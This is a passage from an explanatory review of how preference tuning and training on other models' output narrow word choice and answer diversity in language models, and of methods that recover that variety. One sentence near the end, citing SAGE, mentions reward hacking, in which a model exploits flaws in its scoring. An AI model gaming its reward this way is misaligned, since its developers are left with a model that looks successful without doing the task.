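### Why these comparisons are hard to interpret

Successive releases rarely differ in only one respect. In Gude and colleagues' study, the older models were base models that continued a text, while the newer ones were instruction-tuned and received explicit instructions. The newer models were also mostly larger and wrote longer sentences. Any of these changes could have caused the narrowing, even if no model had learned from another.

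Default settings change too, and many newer models reason before they answer. Parikh turned reasoning off in 25 models that allow it, and their average score rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, so reasoning had made them noticeably more conventional. Answers are also less varied when models write structured data for other software than when they chat, according to *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026).

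Text length distorts some of the usual measures of diversity. In the 2026 essays, newer models wrote longer texts, which lowers the share of distinct words in a text but raises the total vocabulary. Rudnicka and Juzek point out that length therefore moves these two measures in opposite directions.

Even the same weights can give different counts. When Rudnicka and Juzek reran Mistral-7B with settings as close as possible to the originals, it used 23–25% more contractions than in the 2024 essays. All of these essays were also generated at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.95, which would hide a variant with a 10% probability.

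### One teacher or several

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether fine-tuning a model on answers from several models preserves more variety than fine-tuning it on answers from one. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on answers to about 15,000 questions. The answers came from a Llama model in one version, from four models of different families in another, and from people in a third.

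They then measured perplexity, or how surprising the tuned models' answers were to the original Llama. For the smaller model, it was 1.30 before fine-tuning. It was 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after four and 2.68 after human answers. Across all the versions they tried, training on four sources closed only 8–20% of the gap between training on one source and training on human text. Models trained on four sources also predicted human writing better than those trained on one.

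However, answers can be improbable under the original Llama without differing from one another. A model that gave every user the same Qwen-style answer would score well on this measure. The single teacher was also always a Llama, so the experiment does not separate the effect of having one teacher from the effect of having a closely related one. Repeating it with Qwen as the only teacher would help separate them. There was also only one round of training, so the results don't show how having several teachers would affect models over more rounds.

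In the human experiments, learning from two speakers slowed the growth of accidental patterns, because different speakers tended to have different patterns. The same should hold for teacher models whose habits differ. Rudnicka and Juzek cite a case in which ChatGPT preferred *glucose* and Gemini preferred *sugar* in texts about diabetes. If each model always used its preferred word, a student trained equally on both would receive an even mixture that neither teacher produced.

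But several teachers add no variety where they all choose the same word. If four models always write *sofa*, a student trained on all four sees no more examples of *couch* than a student trained on one. Models from different developers often choose the same word, so adding teachers may do less for variety than adding independent human speakers would.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of inheritance, researchers would need to train two series of models with the same architecture, size, human text and preference data. Each model in one series would also learn from its predecessor's output, while each model in the other would learn from an equal amount of new human text. Repeating both series several times with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

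The measurements should use identical prompts, formats and reasoning settings, with a temperature of 1 and no truncation. Researchers should report each variant as a share of the places where it could have appeared, such as *don't* as a share of all the places where a model could have written either *don't* or *do not*. They should also check whether the context predicts the choice.

Outsiders cannot control the training data of commercial models, and sometimes they cannot control the decoding either. Parikh reached the models through 105 routes, and on 47 of them, asking for a temperature of zero did not reduce the variety of the answers. Some models also disappeared from the service before Parikh had sent them all the requests. A long-running comparison would therefore have to save large samples from each model while it is available.

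Those samples would have to be much larger than the current ones. If *couch* fell from 10% to 9% of the relevant choices between one release and the next, researchers would need about 13,500 choices from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Parikh collected eight answers per request, and Patel and colleagues collected one.

Finally, the test would need human writing from the same years, in case people's own usage was changing. Such writing is getting harder to collect. When Schaeffer and colleagues paid for human answers to three of the requests, they suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

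## Whether lost variants can be recovered or kept

Preference tuning can stop a model from normally writing *couch* without removing its ability to produce the word. After one round of tuning on a 70/30 preference for *sofa* at a beta of 0.1, the model writes *couch* only about once in 43,000 choices, or never if top-p is 0.95. Only trying to elicit *couch* can show whether it is erased in the strongest sense, meaning that nobody can elicit it. In published experiments, suitable prompts recover much of the lost variety, but strong one-sided training can also make a model fail to follow explicit requests.

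### Turning up the temperature

A higher temperature flattens the odds that tuning has sharpened. After a 52/48 preference, a temperature of about 1.36 would bring *couch* back from 4.8% to 10%. After a 70/30 preference, returning it to 10% would take a temperature of about 4.9. Both settings are hard to use because they also make every other unlikely token more probable. Slocum and colleagues show a story sampled at 1.4 that breaks down into non-words and scraps of code. With a top-p of 0.9, they could raise the temperature to about 1.7 before nearly all answers became nonsense, but after a 70/30 preference that cutoff would still exclude *couch*.

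Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models still gave similar answers to open-ended requests at high temperatures. They trace part of this narrowing to chat templates, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's.

### Asking for the other answer

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss that look the same in default output. In default collapse, a model rarely gives a certain kind of answer unless asked, while in steerability loss, asking for it no longer works either.

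They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposite cultural values. They trained models to favour one side on about half of the questions and tested them on the rest. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions to answer from either side. In a separate recognition test, the model had to say which answer matched a described value. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 over twelve training runs.

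| Share of test questions on which the model | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognized the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After the one-sided training, the model chose the trained side's answer whichever side the instructions named. A small number of updates on recognition questions alone made it steerable again and hardly changed its default, which suggests that the training had not erased the other view. The recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, so part of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

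The loss was also smaller when the model wrote in its own words. The model was instructed to take the untrained side, and a judging model rated how well its answers did so. The average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, on a scale where 7 is full agreement and 4 is neutral. The model could still argue for positions that it almost never picked when given two options.

When Dierking and colleagues used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini with unanimous preferences, the default became almost completely one-sided at every beta they tried. Steerability stayed above 80% at a beta of 2 but fell below 25% with stronger tuning at a beta of 0.05, which is within the usual range. Disagreement in the data made the model less one-sided only when the preferences were almost evenly split. With RLHF at a beta of 0.001, Llama chose the trained side on 92% of questions when all the preferences agreed, 93% when a quarter favored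 the other side, and 70% when 45% did.

These experiments isolate a single one-sided signal, whereas ordinary post-training combines many. They also concern cultural values rather than linguistic variants. A comparable test for *couch* would tell a tuned model, without mentioning the word, to write like someone from a region where people say *couch*.

Users can also request a variant by putting examples of it in the prompt. In the earlier test of six models, openings in African American Language (AAL) served as such examples, and they made AAL continuations more likely but rarely the usual choice. Dierking and colleagues also cite a study by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, whose tasks include imitating a person from a few of that person's answers. Across those tasks, released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models.

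### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who described typicality bias, ask a model for several answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. A narrow model asked for one word for a piece of furniture will nearly always give the most likely one. If it is asked for five words with probabilities, its most likely reply is a list, which can include *couch*. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a list approximates the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

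For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to list US states with probabilities, its average over ten trials came close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly for a state, it kept naming California and Texas. A divergence of 0.12 is small for a choice among fifty states, but in a choice between two words, a 10% variant could nearly disappear without the divergence exceeding 0.12.

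Asking for many answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares prompts that do and don't ask for probabilities, using simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it found 92.8% of the valid ones without probabilities and 87.2% with them using one prompt. Using another, it found 76.3% without probabilities and 77.6% with them. Llama 8B did somewhat better with probabilities in both cases. However, a plain list can recover *couch* without showing how often people use the word.

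Either kind of prompt works only for choices a user thinks to ask about. Someone who wants a description of a living room, for example, will not request five versions of every sentence in case a construction is missing.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Further training takes the most effort, but it can change the default itself. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

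C = Σ p²

For a 90/10 mixture, C is 0.82. They divided each model's C by the human figure, so a ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform. A model that always wrote *sofa* would score 1.22, and one that used both words equally often would score 0.61.

They fine-tuned four small models on answers to three social surveys, telling the model each time which demographic group to speak for. They also fine-tuned the same models on people's solutions to programming problems, comparing solutions by structural similarity instead of exact matches. The table gives median ratios, with the range across the three surveys.

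| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, after | Programs, before | Programs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning made the uniform models more varied and the overly varied ones less so. On the surveys, it took roughly 3,000 examples to bring every median within 10% of the human level. Smaller sets could make results worse, as when Qwen3.5-2B went from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 on one survey before recovering. The starting figure for Qwen3.5-4B's programs is doubtful because only 13.5% of them were valid Python.

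The ratio doesn't show which answer is missing. A model that wrote *couch* 90% of the time and *sofa* 10% would score a perfect 1. But Skobelev and colleagues also compared the full distributions of survey answers, and the typical distance between the model's answers and people's answers fell for every model on every survey.

They prove that the gap in collision probability has a limit:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

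Here p is the human distribution and q is the model's. Fine-tuning on enough human answers reduces the divergence on the right, so the gap on the left must eventually close. With few examples, chance errors tend to make a model's answers less varied, as drift does, although the model's existing biases can outweigh this effect. This guarantee does not cover preference tuning, whose optimum may differ from the human mixture, and collecting more comparisons would not remove that difference.

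The survey experiment trained and tested models on the same questions, so it shows only that fine-tuning can restore the mixture for choices that appear in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on human sentences with *couch* would bring back *couch*, but not necessarily any other word. Even if *couch* returned, that would not prove the model had kept its knowledge of the word, since the new sentences could have taught it from scratch.

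### Missing from the next model's data

A model's successor may not learn a form that the model can produce on request. If a tuned model calls a sofa a *couch* once in 43,000 times, 50,000 ordinary sentences about sofas will contain *couch* about once on average, with a 31% chance of not containing it at all. The model might name *couch* if asked for another word for a sofa, but few of the prompts used to generate training data include that question.

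The same thing can happen during reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) points out that once a model's sampled answers become alike, feedback only compares repeats of the same solution.

A developer can use the recovery methods when generating training data. Zhang and colleagues did this with verbalized sampling, and models trained on the more varied examples performed better at mathematics. To preserve *couch* this way, a developer would have to specifically request alternatives for that word choice with each new model.

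### Changing the training objective

Recovery would be less necessary if tuning preserved both words in the first place. The KL penalty in ordinary preference tuning combines two incentives, as an identity given by Juneja and colleagues makes clear:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The first term is the entropy of the new model, which favours variety. The second favours answers that are likely under the reference model. Because beta multiplies both, lowering it to give reward more influence also weakens the incentive for variety.

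Slocum and colleagues give the two terms separate weights, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning:

average reward + α H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

If a share p of raters prefer *sofa*, the best model's odds of *sofa* against *couch* are

(reference odds)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

In ordinary tuning, α equals β. If α is instead 1 and β is 0.1, and 70% of raters prefer *sofa*, the odds are 2.9 to 1 in favor of *sofa*. *Couch* then has a 26% share, which is close to the 30% of raters who prefer it and well above its original 10%.

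In Mistral-7B models tuned with Soft Preference Learning, quality eventually fell as α rose, though less steeply than with a higher temperature. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On hard school problems, a larger α lowered the chance of success on the first attempt but raised it over many attempts. With 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10%. Values of α between beta and 1 worked best overall.

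GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and alter the reward. Every answer y that scores above a threshold receives

R(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

where z is the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. A rare answer gets a bonus that exactly cancels its initial disadvantage, so all good answers become equally probable at the optimum. *Sofa* and *couch* would each have 50%. If *couch* scored below the threshold, it would get no bonus and would fall to one use in 43,000, as before. In their tests on language models and on models that generate molecules, both quality and diversity improved.

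Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides the reward for each outcome o by the outcome's current probability. Training then maximizes

average of r(o) / p(o)

treating p(o) as a fixed number in each update. Common outcomes no longer receive more reinforcement merely for being common, and the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. In a test with four equally good regions on a grid, the standard algorithm settled on one region, while the new version covered all four and reduced the distance from the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On reasoning and molecule tasks, it matched or exceeded the standard algorithm's performance.

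Two words with equal rewards would again end up at 50% each. With scores from a reward model, the result is less clear because it changes when the same constant is added to both scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, rewards of 1.85 and 1 express the same preference as 10.85 and 10, but inverse scaling would give *couch* 35% in the first case and 48% in the second. The program also estimates probabilities by counting repeated outcomes in a group of answers. Long answers are nearly all different, so the program would have to identify and count uses of *sofa* and *couch* instead of whole answers.

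Only a method from Dierking and colleagues lets a developer aim for 10% directly. It adds a penalty, with a weight λ, for departing from a chosen distribution q. Without the KL penalty's help, a strong reward could still shift the mixture, but it could not drive a share in q to zero. The resulting share of each kind of answer is proportional to

(share under ordinary tuning)^(1 − a) × q^a, where a = λ / (λ + β)

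In a small test on a Llama model, researchers rewarded one cultural value while moving the balance on another closer to a target. The method protects only the choices that the developer names, so a target for *sofa* and *couch* would not protect variation in contractions.

The experiments with these four methods cover single rounds of tuning. The last column of the next table is calculated from the methods' formulas and shows what would happen if each tuned model became the next reference. Beta is 0.1 throughout, and *couch* starts at 10%.

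| Objective | Raters indifferent, one round | 70% prefer *sofa*, one round | 70% prefer *sofa*, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 10% | 0.002% | approaches zero |
| Separate entropy weight, α = 0.2 | 25% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Separate entropy weight, α = 1 | 45% | 26% | 28% |
| Altered reward, both words above the threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Inverse probability scaling, rewards of 1.85 and 1 for the 70% case, no KL penalty | 50% | 35% | 35% |
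| Target of 10%, λ = 1 | 10% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Under ordinary tuning, the log odds of *sofa* grow without limit. When α is larger than β, each round also shrinks the log odds it inherits, and they settle at log(p / (1 − p)) / (α − β), whatever the original mixture was. The end point of a chain of Bayesian samplers is also independent of where it started, but it reflects a learner's prior, while this one reflects the raters and the developer's settings.

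Other approaches are harder to express in this way. According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening or replacing the KL penalty on checkable tasks can help a model solve more problems over many attempts. But it often makes training unstable and can lower first-attempt accuracy or lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of answers in response to special tokens. If one token always led to *sofa* and another to *couch*, both words would survive, but each would be fully predictable from its token, much as the plural markers became predictable when people tied them to particular animals.

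### Errors are variants too

A method that protects *couch* may also protect mistakes. The rare form *goed* competes with *went*, just as a wrong answer to a sum competes with the right one. If 80% of raters choose the correct answer and the rest make mistakes, a model that matched them would be wrong 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such noise may be one reason quality fell at large values of α. Amplifying the majority's choice cancels out random errors, as a majority vote does.

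One solution is to remove errors before deciding which variants to preserve. Skobelev and colleagues based their human standard only on accepted programs, about 1.8 million of the 3.3 million Python submissions in their source. The threshold in the altered reward has a similar purpose.

This works well if a checker can tell good answers from bad ones, but people may disagree about what counts as an error in language. Negative concord, for example, is an error in mainstream English but grammatical in AAL. If the threshold relied on a reward model that gave AAL lower scores, the altered reward would spread probability evenly over mainstream answers and would not protect the dialect.

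### Who sets the target

The methods also have different targets for how common *couch* should be. In this example, people write it 10% of the time, 30% of raters prefer it, and treating good answers equally would make it half of the output. Equal treatment would also make *settee* and *davenport* as common as *sofa*, which is more variety than people produce. The right amount of variety also depends on the task. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's survey answers were about as varied as people's, and its programs were more varied than people's.

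Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the target and leave how to choose it to later research. In practice, they apply the target to a collection of prompts as a whole, because they consider the overall balance more important than whether a model varies its answer to one repeated request. For words, this leaves a loophole, because a model could meet an overall target of 10% for *couch* by using the word only for leather couches.

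A single target suits dialects even less. In the earlier example, negative concord had a 4% share in the whole corpus but an 80% share in text by AAL writers. A model that aimed for 4% everywhere would put *ain't nobody* into some business letters and remove it from most AAL text. A separate target for each context would be better, or users could say which forms they want, since not every AAL speaker wants replies in AAL.

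Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be useful when a model has no information about the user. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. A default of *sofa* would be similarly harmless to someone who prefers *couch*, as long as the model could still switch after tuning.
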